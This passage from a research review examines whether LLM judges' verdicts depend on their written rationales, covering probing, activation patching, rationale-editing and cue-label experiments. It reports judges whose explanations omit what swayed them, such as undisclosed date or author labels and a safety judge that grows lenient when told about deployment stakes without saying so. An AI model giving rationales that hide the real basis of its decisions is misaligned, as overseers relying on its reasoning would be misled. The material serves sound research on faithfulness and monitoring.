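where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are values learned from labeled examples, and σ turns the result into a probability. If a probe can predict the verdict from activations recorded before the rationale, information about the verdict was present by then. The model may or may not have used that information.

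Activation patching tests whether the activations at a chosen layer and token can change a model's output. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies those activations from the first run into the second, lets the second run finish, and checks whether its output changes.

Probes and interventions can give very different results on the same model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a probe predicted with 79.4% accuracy whether Gemma-2-9B would silently ignore an error inserted into its reasoning, 12 points better than always guessing the more common outcome. The researchers also pushed the model's activations along a direction from a related probe. This never changed the model's behavior in 726 attempts on cases where it had ignored the error. Pushing along eight directions at once did change its behavior in 14 of 57 cases where it had followed the error.

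Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, used patching to measure the bypass directly. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on eight arithmetic, logic and factual questions. They replaced the activations over the chain of thought with activations from a run that had no chain of thought, and recorded how far the log-probability of a fixed reference answer fell. As a control they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen tokens elsewhere. With Δ for each fall, their measure of the influence of the chain is

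(Δ_chain − Δ_control) / (Δ_chain + Δ_control),

or 0 if the control fell further.

Four of the eight questions scored 0, including both factual ones. Two logic questions scored highest, at 0.37 and 0.56. The paper gives the mean as 0.166, but the eight values in its table average 0.14. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues subtract the score from 1, call the result the degree of bypass, and conclude that bypass is the dominant pattern.

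The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. If patching the chain lowers the answer's log-probability by 2 and the control lowers it by 1, the score is only 0.33 and the "bypass" is 0.67, even though patching the chain cut the answer's probability to about a seventh. A score of 0 can also mean that the control lowered the log-probability just as much, which seems to have happened for two of the four zeros. Before any patching, even the most likely reference answer had a probability of only about 5 in a million (a log-probability of −12.3), so the test measured small models' sensitivity on text they would almost never write. The pilot is useful mainly as a demonstration of the method.

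### Inside fifty judges

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) ran the largest study of this kind on actual judges, *Opening LLM Judges*. They read the activations of 50 open-weight judges on eight benchmarks of answer pairs and intervened on 41 of the judges.

On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better on the surface, the judges' verdicts matched the human label 45.6% of the time, which is below chance. Probes trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. Length alone predicts the label on this benchmark about 80% of the time, but the probes still reached 68.6% after the effects of length and eight other surface features were removed. With shuffled labels, they scored 50.7%. The activations of a judge that picks the wrong answer often contain enough information to pick the right one.

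For the patching experiment, Mukherjee and Sitaram ran each judge on pairs of answers in both orders. They copied the activations at the "decision position", where the judge is about to give its verdict, from one run into the other. Copying at the bottom of the network should change nothing, because the token at that position is the same in both runs, while copying at the top replaces the verdict. The median for the lowest layer at which the copy flipped most verdicts was 58% of the way up the network. Decoding the verdict directly from the activations, with the model's own output layer, worked only from about 91%. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, patching flipped the verdict at a lower layer than decoding could find it. When judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed later, between 90% and 100% of the way up. These depths are approximate, since the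 researchers tried ten layers and only 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims that readers often merge. Information is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations. Activations are causally influential if changing them changes the verdict. Information is used if the judge relied on it to form its own verdict. Their probes show that human preferences are decodable, and their interventions show that mid-network activations influence the verdict, but they say they have not established use. Consistent with this, the layer at which a judge's verdict could be flipped did not predict how much a probe improved on that judge (correlation 0.06).

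The study has less bearing on whether the rationale matters than its title suggests. "Early" here means low in the network during the processing of one token, not early in the text of a rationale. The method reads the verdict from the scores of the verdict tokens at a single position, and the paper doesn't describe the judge writing its reasons first. The appendix lists a "CoT pre-commit" fraction of about 0.80, which may come from a test with written reasoning, but the paper doesn't describe the experiment. If the judges wrote nothing first, the verdict had no rationale to depend on. If some of them did, the decision position came after the text, so the flip at 58% is compatible with any amount of influence from it.

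These may also not be the verdicts the judges would have given. Before further training, one of the judges, Mistral-Small-24B, produced a readable verdict in the expected format only 0.3% of the time. Reading its verdict from token scores is therefore much like the forced reading that was so sensitive to position in small Qwen judges.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) studies judges that reason before giving a verdict. Three small Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B wrote brief reasoning, a confidence score and a verdict on 534 pairs of answers. A probe read the activations just before the verdict token and predicted whether the judge would choose differently if the answers swapped places. Given one pair where the verdict flips and one where it doesn't, the probe rated the first as more likely to flip between 62% and 85% of the time, depending on the judge. It beat a combination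 of stated confidence, verdict-token scores, answer lengths and the verdict itself by 6 to 11 points, and it still worked on a second benchmark without retraining.

So the activations show signs of an unstable verdict that the judge's stated confidence doesn't fully reflect. But the probe reads them after the rationale, so it can't show whether the instability was already there when the judge finished reading the answers or came from the reasoning. Shaik and colleagues claim only that the information is decodable, which is all their design supports. Running the same probe on the last token before the rationale would help separate the two possibilities. The same limit applies to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), which probes reasoning judges at their last token to estimate how likely the verdict is to be correct.

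### A foreseeable verdict

Even if a verdict was predictable at the second sentence of the rationale, the remaining sentences may still have helped produce it. Someone who knows that 61 × 67 is 4,087 can predict what a calculator will print, but the calculator still has to do the multiplication.

The problem is worst for judges that are usually right. Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 95% of pairs. A probe that detects the better answer before the rationale begins will then predict about 95% of the verdicts, whether the judge decides directly or works out its verdict in the rationale. The judge's errors are more informative, because a probe that predicts in advance which pairs the judge will get wrong has found something closer to the judge's own leaning.

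Jo looked for such a leaning in the car-wash question, using a second model that answers questions about activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, this "activation oracle" answered "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that went on to say "walk", compared with 17% on unrelated text. It also answered "walk" in five of the six runs that went on to say "drive". Jo suggests that walking was the model's default and that longer reasoning sometimes overrode it. If so, a model can have an early leaning and still change its answer. But the oracle gave those five wrong answers when almost all the reasoning had been written, so it may have been detecting the question's general association with walking. Its accuracy also depended heavily on how it was asked. On text that already contained "walk" as the answer, it was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked an open question and 11 of 16 when asked to choose between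 walking and driving.

Cox and colleagues (2026), whose work Jo describes, found stronger evidence of early commitment. They predicted answers from activations at the last token before the chain of thought, and flipped more than half of the answers by pushing those activations in the opposite direction. The activations therefore influence the answer as well as predict it. The text may still have affected the answer too, because a change made before the reasoning starts can alter the reasoning, which can then alter the answer. To isolate the activations' direct effect, an experimenter would have to push them while holding the original text fixed.

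Truncation can also miss a rationale's influence. It tests whether the model needs the rest of the text to reach its verdict, but text the model doesn't need can still change that verdict. The first of the two invented judges in the notebooks example still chose B without a rationale, so a truncation test that records only its choice would count the verdict as settled from the start. But a false rationale made the same judge switch to A.

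A rationale can still be true when the judge settles on its score early. The second invented judge hardly needed its text to reach a score, but that text may still have described its real reason. Lanham and colleagues also note that post-hoc reasoning is not necessarily unfaithful.

### Easy and hard tasks

How early an answer settles depends heavily on how hard the task is for the model. Lanham and colleagues compared answers with and without reasoning across models of different sizes. On seven of eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. They then varied the difficulty directly by having models add 2 to 16 numbers. Answers with and without reasoning matched more often for larger models and, within each model, for easier sums.

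In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, cut the text there and let the model continue. The table gives the percentage of continuations that ended in a wrong answer.

| Model | Grade-school mathematics | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
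| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma's accuracy without tampering fell from 86.5% to 57.9% across the same three sets, so it followed its written reasoning more closely as the questions got harder for it. The kind of error doesn't explain this trend. Altered numbers misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases in grade-school mathematics and 64.5% in harder multi-step arithmetic. Within MMLU, where the format and the types of error were constant, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

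The rates for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations and found that 24% had followed the error, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The order of the three sets stayed the same. DeepSeek's distilled model, which was trained in reasoning, recovered from most errors and did not fit the pattern neatly. All three models are small, and none was acting as a judge.

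An error a quarter of the way through the reasoning spread to the answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for an error three quarters of the way through. This is partly because a late error has fewer steps left to affect, but the difference also fits the finding that answers often stop changing before the text ends.

If judges behave the same way, their rationales should matter most on pairs near the limit of what they can assess. Results from the Qwen3 judges described earlier give some support to this, since turning on thinking changed far more of their verdicts on difficult chat than on ordinary chat. A truncation test on easy pairs might therefore show that nearly every verdict is settled at the start, but that result would not apply to harder ones.

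## Rewriting the rationale

An experimenter can also give the judge a complete rationale with altered claims, as in the last row of the notebooks table. This counterfactual edit keeps everything else the judge reads fixed, and the judge continues from the altered text to its verdict. Any change in the verdict must then come from the new words, not from missing text.

### Four edits to one sentence

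The judge in the notebooks example wrote a reason and a conclusion, and chose B. An experimenter can change the reason, the conclusion, both, or only the wording.

| Edit | Text before the verdict |
|---|---|
| None | A gets the discount wrong, since a quarter of 48 is 12, so B is better. |
| Conclusion flipped | A gets the discount wrong, since a quarter of 48 is 12, so A is better. |
| Reasons flipped | B gets the discount wrong, since a quarter of 48 is 14, so B is better. |
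| Both flipped | B gets the discount wrong, since a quarter of 48 is 14, so A is better. |
| Paraphrase | Taking 25% off $48 saves $12, not the $14 that A has, so B is the better answer. |

If the verdict moves to A when only the conclusion flips but stays at B when only the reasons flip, the judge is copying the last few words of the rationale. The opposite pattern means that it weighs the stated reasons and overrides a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. A verdict that moves only when both parts flip is harder to interpret. Either part may be enough to keep the verdict at B, or the judge may go back to the answers whenever its rationale contradicts itself, which happens after either single flip. If no edit moves the verdict, the judge may be basing it directly on the answers, or it may have detected the false statement and ignored it. The paraphrase should not change any verdicts.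 If it does, the other edits are evidence of an effect only to the extent that they change more verdicts than the paraphrase does.

Probabilities let the experimenter separate the pulls of the two parts. Let *R* be 1 if the reasons favor B and −1 if they favor A, and let *C* be the same for the conclusion. A simple model of the judge is then

log [p(B) / p(A)] = d + aR + cC,

where *d* is the direct pull of the two answers, and *a* and *c* are the pulls of the reasons and the conclusion. With the invented values d = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 2, the probability of B is 0.97 for the original text, 0.38 with the conclusion flipped, 0.92 with the reasons flipped and 0.18 with both flipped. An experimenter who tried only the last edit would see a very large effect and might credit the reasons, which supplied just a fifth of the shift in log-odds.

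### Edits tested on graders and judges

Nobody seems to have published all four edits on an LLM judge. In the closest experiment, *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), twelve open models graded 1,233 written chemistry answers from students rather than from other models. For each answer, the model filled in a rubric of six to eight weighted true-or-false entries and then gave a grade. The researchers kept the student's answer, changed the rubric entries, and asked for the grade again. They flipped some entries if the model had filled in the rubric correctly, and corrected the wrong entries if it had not. The grade is a fixed function of the entries, so every edited rubric implies exactly one grade. The table gives percentages for seven of the models.

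| Model | Grade fits its own rubric | Grade fits the edited rubric | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 58 | 36 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 28 | 21 | 5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 92 | 74 | 68 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63 | 71 | 52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 85 | 86 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 70 | 77 | 64 |
| Qwen3 235B | 83 | 83 | 70 |

Somov and colleagues focus on the drop from the first column to the last, and conclude that such structures are "influential context rather than stable causal mediators". For grading, that seems too pessimistic. The last column requires two successes, so a model that sometimes adds wrongly will usually score lower there than in the first column, even if it follows edited rubrics as well as its own. If the two successes were independent, Qwen3 32B would achieve both 0.85 × 0.86 = 73% of the time, and the reported figure is 75%. A grade also counts as a failure unless it is exactly right, so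 a model that moves the grade in the right direction but makes an addition error is counted the same as one that ignored the edit. The three largest models matched the edited rubric at least as often as they had matched their own, which is good evidence that their grades depended on the rubric.

When the models instead passed the entries to a program that did the sum, the drop shrank to 2 points or less for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, though it stayed at 26 points for Gemma-2 2B. Arithmetic errors therefore explain much of the failure. But the program always computes the grade from the entries, so this version only tests whether the model copies them correctly.

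The same models followed edits much less when they could solve the task without the intermediate text. In predicting the output of a short program, which is not a judging task, Qwen3 235B gave an output that fitted its own written trace 74% of the time and one that fitted the edited trace only 17% of the time, since it could work out the real output from the program itself. Grading was harder to do without the intermediate text, and the models averaged only 27% accuracy without a rubric. A judge comparing two answers probably falls between these two cases, closer to the program task when the pair is easy. Rubric entries are also small verdicts, so the grading result shows that models add up their own partial judgments, but it is little evidence of whether an argument in prose would persuade them.

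A verdict given without reasons can also move a judge's score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and gave a "prior score", which was a random number below 4. The average score fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the drop was distinguishable from zero for seven of the eight judges. In a separate test on company data with human labels, a wrong prior label changed 10.18% of correct judgments to that label. The prior score was part of the prompt, so the experiment changed *x*, not the judge's rationale. The prompt also added an attempt number, and in the models the researchers probed more closely, the size of the prior score mattered much less than its presence.

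A judge's written reasons can fail to change its verdict. In one condition of *Cherry-pick Override*, judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. Most of the judges that gave one-sided verdicts on mixed evidence had usually listed the counterevidence themselves. Two open-weight judges had done so less often, in 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 such cases. Because nobody edited the lists, the results show that reasons and verdict can conflict, but not what would resolve the conflict.

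Other work on judges and reward models uses rewritten or borrowed critiques but doesn't test the verdict in this way. Sun and colleagues altered judges' rationales to see whether their scoring method would detect the changes, not whether the judge's verdict would change. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) gave reward models critiques written by other models. This usually raised their accuracy, but critiques from the small LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered it for a reward model built on LLaMA-7B. Bad critiques can evidently reduce accuracy, but the comparison is again between separately trained models.

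### The closing statement

Most editing experiments come from question answering and mathematics. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put an error into one step of a model's reasoning, cut everything after it, and measured the margin by which the model preferred the right answer over the best wrong one. Their score is

100 × (margin before − margin after) / |margin before|,

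so 0 means no effect and 100 means that the margin has gone. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, errors did the most damage when they came 70% to 85% of the way through. In grade-school mathematics the peak was at the fifth of six steps. Ye and colleagues call this point the reasoning horizon and argue that later steps contribute little.

Their results also show how a single score can be misread. On a logic task, the score was 84.3 for Llama-3.1-8B and 20.6 for DeepSeek-Coder, but −52.5 for Gemma-2-9B, which got 99% of the questions right. The negative score means that errors in the text increased Gemma's margin by about half, so the text had a sizable effect in an unexpected direction. They instead take the score to mean that Gemma's reasoning tokens had no effect on its prediction.

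The late peak may have a simpler explanation. In a worked arithmetic problem, one of the last steps usually states the result. An error there may lead to a wrong answer because the model copies that number, whatever role the earlier steps played.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this explanation on grade-school mathematics problems whose solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". With Qwen2.5-3B, errors in the first or middle third of the solution did not affect accuracy, while errors in the last third cut it from 97% to 21%. When Garcia removed only the closing line and repeated the test on 300 problems, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points instead of 76, and errors in the middle third lowered it most, by 6 points. From the first test alone, an experimenter would normally conclude that the last steps matter most to the reasoning.

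A second experiment tested every pairing of correct or corrupted reasoning with a correct or wrong closing line. These are the same combinations as flipping the conclusion, the reasons, both or neither. The figures are the percentage of right answers.

| Reasoning | Closing line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35 |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95 | 99 |
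| Corrupted | Wrong | 2 | 5 |

Garcia correctly concludes that the closing line matters far more than the reasoning. But the estimate that reasoning adds only 1 to 5 points comes only from rows with a correct closing line, which hid how much the reasoning mattered. When the closing line was wrong, correct reasoning raised accuracy from 2% to 40% in one model and from 5% to 35% in the other.

Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, but 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a header above the question. A stronger closing statement raised the rate to 100%. The effect weakens in larger models of the same family. With the same kind of closing line that produced the 59% rate, Qwen2.5 followed the wrong answer 6% of the time at 14 billion parameters and 1% at 32 billion. Size isn't the only factor, though, since Qwen3-14B still followed it 48%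 of the time. The confound may be small in the much larger models that now do a lot of judging, but nobody has run this test on them, so an experimenter would have to check.

Judges' rationales are especially prone to this problem because so many of them end by naming the winner. If an experimenter rewrites the second half of a rationale, changing "so B is better" to "so A is better" in the process, and the verdict changes, then the verdict depends on the rationale by the definition used here. But it may depend only on that closing statement, so the change doesn't prove that the judge weighs its arguments. Judges might be less susceptible than Garcia's models, because a judge can often pick the better answer with no rationale at all. Qwen2.5-3B solved only 6% of the problems without the written solution, so it had little else to base its answer on when the closing line was wrong.

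The reasons can still affect the verdict when the judge copies it from the last line. In the original run, the judge may have worked out that a quarter of 48 is 12, written "so B is better" because of it, and then copied B into the verdict. In that case, the reasons determine the verdict through the concluding sentence. Flipping the reasons while keeping that sentence fixed blocks this path and will show no effect. To include it, the experimenter has to edit the reasons, delete the conclusion, and let the judge write a new one. Garcia's models seemed to work out the answer as they wrote, since they rarely had it after the first step, but they followed the closing line when they read a finished solution.

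### Silent correction

A judge that reads "a quarter of 48 is 14" in its rationale may redo the calculation, detect the error, and still choose B without mentioning it. The verdict is then unchanged, just as it would be if the judge never used the rationale. But this judge may rely on its rationale whenever the rationale is correct.

Two studies of reasoning models tried to separate such cases by reading what the model wrote next. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) placed a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the thinking stage of twelve open models and let them continue. The 7,186 problems cover seven tasks, including mathematics, code, law and paper review. The last of these, deciding whether a research paper is acceptable, is close to judging. An output had to meet two conditions to pass. First, its reasoning, explanation and answer had to take the same position, or openly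 point out the flaw that justified a change. Second, the injected argument had to change the position of the later reasoning or of the answer. The models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly on the first condition. Failures were more common in mathematics and code than in law and paper review.

Silent correction fails the first condition because the model abandons the injected argument without saying why. The reported failure rate therefore doesn't measure how often reasoning has no influence. Taken literally, the published formula also fails a model that openly identifies the flaw and returns to its original reasoning and answer, which many people would call the right response, because nothing has changed from the run without the injection.

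Xiong and colleagues, by contrast, counted an open correction as faithful. Besides editing the conclusions of thinking drafts, as described earlier, they inserted a misleading step and let six open models finish the draft. Some steps restated the multiple-choice options under shifted letters, so that A became B. Others put a mistake into the option the model had chosen. A draft counted as faithful if the model followed the step and changed its conclusion to match, or if it explicitly rejected the step and kept its conclusion. The models' average faithfulness rates ranged from 46% to 58% on difficult science questions and from 49% to 68% on a set of factual questions.

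The wording of the inserted step mattered a lot. QwQ-32B treated shifted letters consistently 40% of the time when the step continued the line of thought and 69% of the time when it was phrased as a second look. A judge might likewise ignore a false sentence in the middle of its rationale but act on it if it began with "Wait". The effect of stronger instructions varied by model. When Somov and colleagues told Qwen3 8B that someone might have altered its rubric and that the altered version took priority, the share of chemistry grades that fitted both rubrics rose from 52% to 62%. The same instruction lowered Llama-3.1 8B's share from 27% to 21%.

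More sensitivity to edits is not always better. *CRoS* (2026), a project on making answers depend on written reasoning, reports that rewarding models in training for changing their answers after someone inserts a mistake can make them explore less and correct themselves less. Inserted errors are then more likely to affect the final answer. A judge trained this way would do very well on the four edits but would be more easily misled by its own mistakes.

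### Text the judge would not have written

Editing the rationale, like using filler or masking, can give the judge unfamiliar input. A judge that can see both answers would seldom write that B got the discount wrong, so its reaction to that claim may be weak evidence of how it treats the rationales it normally writes.

Small wording changes can themselves cause odd behavior. In an early version of the closing-line test, Garcia replaced the line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Phi-3-mini then put a minus sign in front of 58 of 100 answers, and Qwen2.5-7B in front of 94. A more neutral sentence removed most of the problem. If a judge had received such a filler, the experimenter might have mistakenly blamed the resulting errors on the missing conclusion.

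To screen for this, Ye and colleagues kept an altered text only if its length was within two tokens of the original's and the model's prediction error on it was at most 1.5 times that on the original in mathematics, or 3.5 times in the other tasks. They also made paraphrases as a control. The screening removes clumsy sentences, but it can leave fluent ones that are absurd given the two answers.

Who wrote the text seems to matter less. Garcia's 3-billion-parameter model followed a wrong closing line in 69% of the solutions it had written itself and 63% of those it was given, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Xiong and colleagues also found average rates on each model's own drafts within four points of those on drafts from other models.

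The judge itself is a better source of replacement text. If a judge sometimes picks A and sometimes B for the same pair, an experimenter can swap a real rationale for A with a real rationale for B. Such pairs are probably not rare. To collect training data, Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments on each of about 12,000 pairs, and about 5,000 of the pairs received both right and wrong verdicts. But the eight judgments came from two models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B, so a single judge would produce fewer such pairs. The method also doesn't work for pairs on which a judge always gives the same verdict, where the experimenter can only use a made-up edit.

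### What a clean test would need

The experimenter would start with two real rationales that reach opposite verdicts on the same pair of answers, split each into its reasons and its concluding sentence, and combine each set of reasons with each conclusion to make four versions. A fifth version would omit the conclusion and let the judge write its own. The experimenter would also need paraphrases of each version for comparison, and would run every version with the answers in both orders. Any thinking stage would have to be held fixed or switched off, because the judge could copy its verdict from a draft that ends by naming the winner.

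Some edits should also be easier for the judge to check than others. The judge can recompute a quarter of 48, but it can't calculate whether A explains the discount more clearly than B. If false claims about clarity change the verdict and false sums don't, the verdict depends on the rationale, and the judge corrects the errors it can check. If neither changes the verdict, silent correction is a much less likely explanation. People would then have to label a sample of the continuations, because only the text after the edit can show whether the judge accepted, disputed or ignored the claim.

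Such a test is practical mainly on open-weight judges. Han and colleagues report that commercial reasoning models often have safeguards, such as signature checks, that make their reasoning hard to edit. When the researchers tried supplying the altered reasoning in an extra conversation turn, the models often treated it as text written by the user.

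## Changing what the judge reads

The edits described so far altered the judge's own text. An experimenter can instead alter the input *x*, let the judge write without interference, and compare the results. This also works on commercial judges, because the experimenter doesn't need to control their reasoning.

One form of the test adds a cue unrelated to quality, such as a label naming the author. The verdict should stay the same, and if it changes, a complete rationale would mention the cue. The other form changes something that should matter, such as a sum in one of the answers, and the verdict should change. In both forms the rationale can change along with *x*, so neither form alone measures whether the verdict depends on the rationale.

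### Labels that should not matter

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better of two answers and give a brief reason. The judges saw 100 pairs from ELI5, a collection of Reddit users' explanations of factual questions, and 100 from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Below the two answers, the prompt included a made-up label for each, such as "Response 2 was written recently (in 2025)". Different labels described the answer's source, its date, or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The researchers then swapped the two labels and changed nothing else.

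The verdict shift in the table is how much more often, in percentage points, a judge chose the first answer when that answer had the favored label than when the other answer had it. The acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that mention the label.

| Judge | Dataset | Favored label | Verdict shift | Acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | LitBench | 2025, over 1950 | 71 | 0% |
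| Qwen3-235B | LitBench | Educated, over uneducated | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | LitBench | Human, over language model | 45 | 1.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | LitBench | Old author, over young | 29 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | ELI5 | 2025, over 1950 | 30 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ELI5 | 2025, over 1950 | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | ELI5 | 2025, over 1950 | 32 | 57% |

Gender labels shifted verdicts by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction, which is a rough guide to how much shift to expect from chance. Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point shift is far larger. Its rationales for the LitBench stories never mentioned the dates, although the dates must have decided most of its choices.

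A label's mention in a rationale doesn't show that it influenced the verdict, either. The author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's ELI5 rationales, but the model's verdicts shifted by only 3 points.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the shifts may differ in size for current models. *The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, 2025) had reported a smaller version of the experiment with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On LitBench, GPT-4o preferred recent stories by 16 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 4.

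The rationales of some newer judges do mention what sways their scores. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a DeepSeek model on answers with and without citations. When asked only for its preference, GPT-5.5 scored full answers at 98 with citations and 67 without. When a cited answer won, the rationales consistently described it as better supported or easier to verify. But the judges also mentioned citations in some pairs they called ties, so the study distinguishes noticing a cue from using it. Citations are also much easier to acknowledge as an influence than an author's age, since many people would count them toward quality.

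### What an acknowledgment rate can hide

Marioriyad and colleagues count mentions across all rationales, including those for verdicts that stayed the same, so intermediate rates are hard to interpret. Qwen3-235B wrote 200 rationales for the ELI5 pairs with date labels, 100 for each arrangement, and 114 of them (57%) mentioned the date. Its 32-point shift means that the verdict changed for at least 32 pairs. If it changed for only those 32, they account for 64 rationales, and the other 136 could contain all 114 mentions. Qwen3-235B may therefore have mentioned the date every time it changed its verdict, or never. A rate of zero, like Claude 3 Haiku's, is easier to interpret because it rules out mentions in the rationales for changed verdicts too.

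The rate also depends on what counts as a mention. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a separate "ambiguous" label for phrases such as "the answer is supposed to be C", which defer to someone without naming them. Automatic detectors can also be inaccurate. The one that Zaman and Srivastava used in question answering agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but mentions were rare, and it found only 31% of them. Only 36% of the passages it flagged mentioned the hint. Their conclusions held when they kept only the chains of thought that contained none of the hint's words.

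Some of the labels may be relevant. A factual explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, so a judge that can't check the facts has some reason to prefer the newer one. Marking down a short story for its date is harder to defend.

More fundamentally, the prompt asked for the selected response first and the reason second, so the experiment tests whether the stated reason is complete, not whether the choice depends on it. It shows that explanations written after a verdict can leave out the main thing that influenced it. If the judge had to write its reasons first, it might have omitted the date just as often, or writing them might have led it to reject the date as a bad reason.

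*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested three judge models, including one that reasons before giving its verdict. They labeled the same 1,520 responses safe or unsafe, with or without a sentence in the system prompt about what the scores would lead to. The largest shift came from the reasoning judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on borderline responses to harmful requests. It called 33.1% of them unsafe with the neutral prompt but 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to the evaluated model being deployed to millions of users. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in any of the 4,560 reasoning traces it produced when the prompt included such a sentence.

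The evidence for the omission is stronger than the evidence for general leniency. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons went in the lenient direction, but that count includes comparisons with no change. Some of these involve refusals that the judge had never called unsafe, so it could not have become more lenient. All three altered prompts are also compared with the same neutral baseline, so an unusually strict baseline run would make all three look lenient. The 9.8-point drop amounts to about 15 of 150 responses, and the judge's answers vary between runs.

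These experiments can find only the influences that someone thought to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search. A language model proposes factors that might affect decisions, and the system varies each one in the input and keeps those that change decisions without appearing in the reasoning. Across seven models and three decision tasks, it found the gender and race biases in hiring that earlier researchers had found by hand, along with effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing. The models made decisions such as whom to hire, but the same search could be run on AI judges.

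### Five label conditions

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, varied the labels more systematically. Five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of a document under these conditions:

| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | Labels crediting one summary to a language model and the other to an older extraction program |
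| Flip | The same labels, the wrong way round |
| Placebo | A credible badge that carries no information |
| Reveal-After | The wrong labels first, then the right ones |

In most of the experiments, the same language model had in fact written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so a strong preference for one could hardly reflect a difference in quality.

With the basic prompt and no labels, the judges split almost evenly between the two summaries. With the "true" labels, three of the five judges chose the first summary, which was credited to the language model, in all 1,000 comparisons. Swapping the labels did not reverse any judge's choices, as it should have if the judges preferred a particular label. Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B still chose the first summary all 1,000 times. The paper's main text describes this as almost no movement toward the wrong label, while its appendix describes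 it as strong anchoring. The counts show that adding labels changed the verdicts, but they don't show that the judges based their choices on the sources named in the labels.

The measurements of the rationales are also doubtful. Tapwal and colleagues define the distance between two explanations as (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and report average distances of 0.75 to 0.81 when the verdict stayed the same. Those distances would require an average cosine of −0.5 or lower, as though two explanations of the same choice had nearly opposite meanings. The figures may instead be another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold.

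### A definition that rewards ignoring the rationale

Tapwal and colleagues start from a formal definition of a faithful explanation. In the notation used here, with *x* for the texts being judged, it is

p(v | x, r) = p(v | x).

This equation is meant to ensure that the explanation adds nothing beyond the evidence. A judge that decides directly from the answers and then writes an unrelated paragraph satisfies it, because a reader can learn nothing about the verdict from that paragraph. A judge that follows its reasoning will often fail. In the earlier invented example, a judge chose B with probability 0.696 overall but 0.99 after a rationale favoring B, and it would count as faithful only if those two numbers were equal.

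A rationale can violate the equation even when it is written after the verdict, because it usually reveals which answer won. The definition therefore doesn't measure whether the verdict depends on the rationale, and it penalizes ordinary agreement between the two whenever the verdict is uncertain.

The experiments use a substitute called cue invariance, which requires both the verdict and the measured properties of the explanation to stay the same when the labels change. This is a reasonable standard for the verdict, but it can penalize an honest explanation. If a label sways a judge and the judge writes "I gave weight to the label", the change in its explanation counts against it. A judge that is swayed but doesn't mention the label, and repeats the same stock phrases, passes that part of the test. Marioriyad and colleagues have a better standard here, which requires the explanation to name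 the cue if the verdict changes.

### Writing the evidence first

*Faithful or Fabricated?* also tests a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them, and may not give a verdict yet. The notes are then locked, and the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes. Finally, it adds up the scores and names a winner.

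Verdicts were much more stable under the evidence-first protocol. When the judges saw wrong labels and then the right ones, 5% to 22% of their verdicts changed under this protocol, compared with 76% to 85% under the basic prompt. A middle version, which listed the four criteria but still asked for the verdict before the explanation, did no better than the basic prompt on this test.

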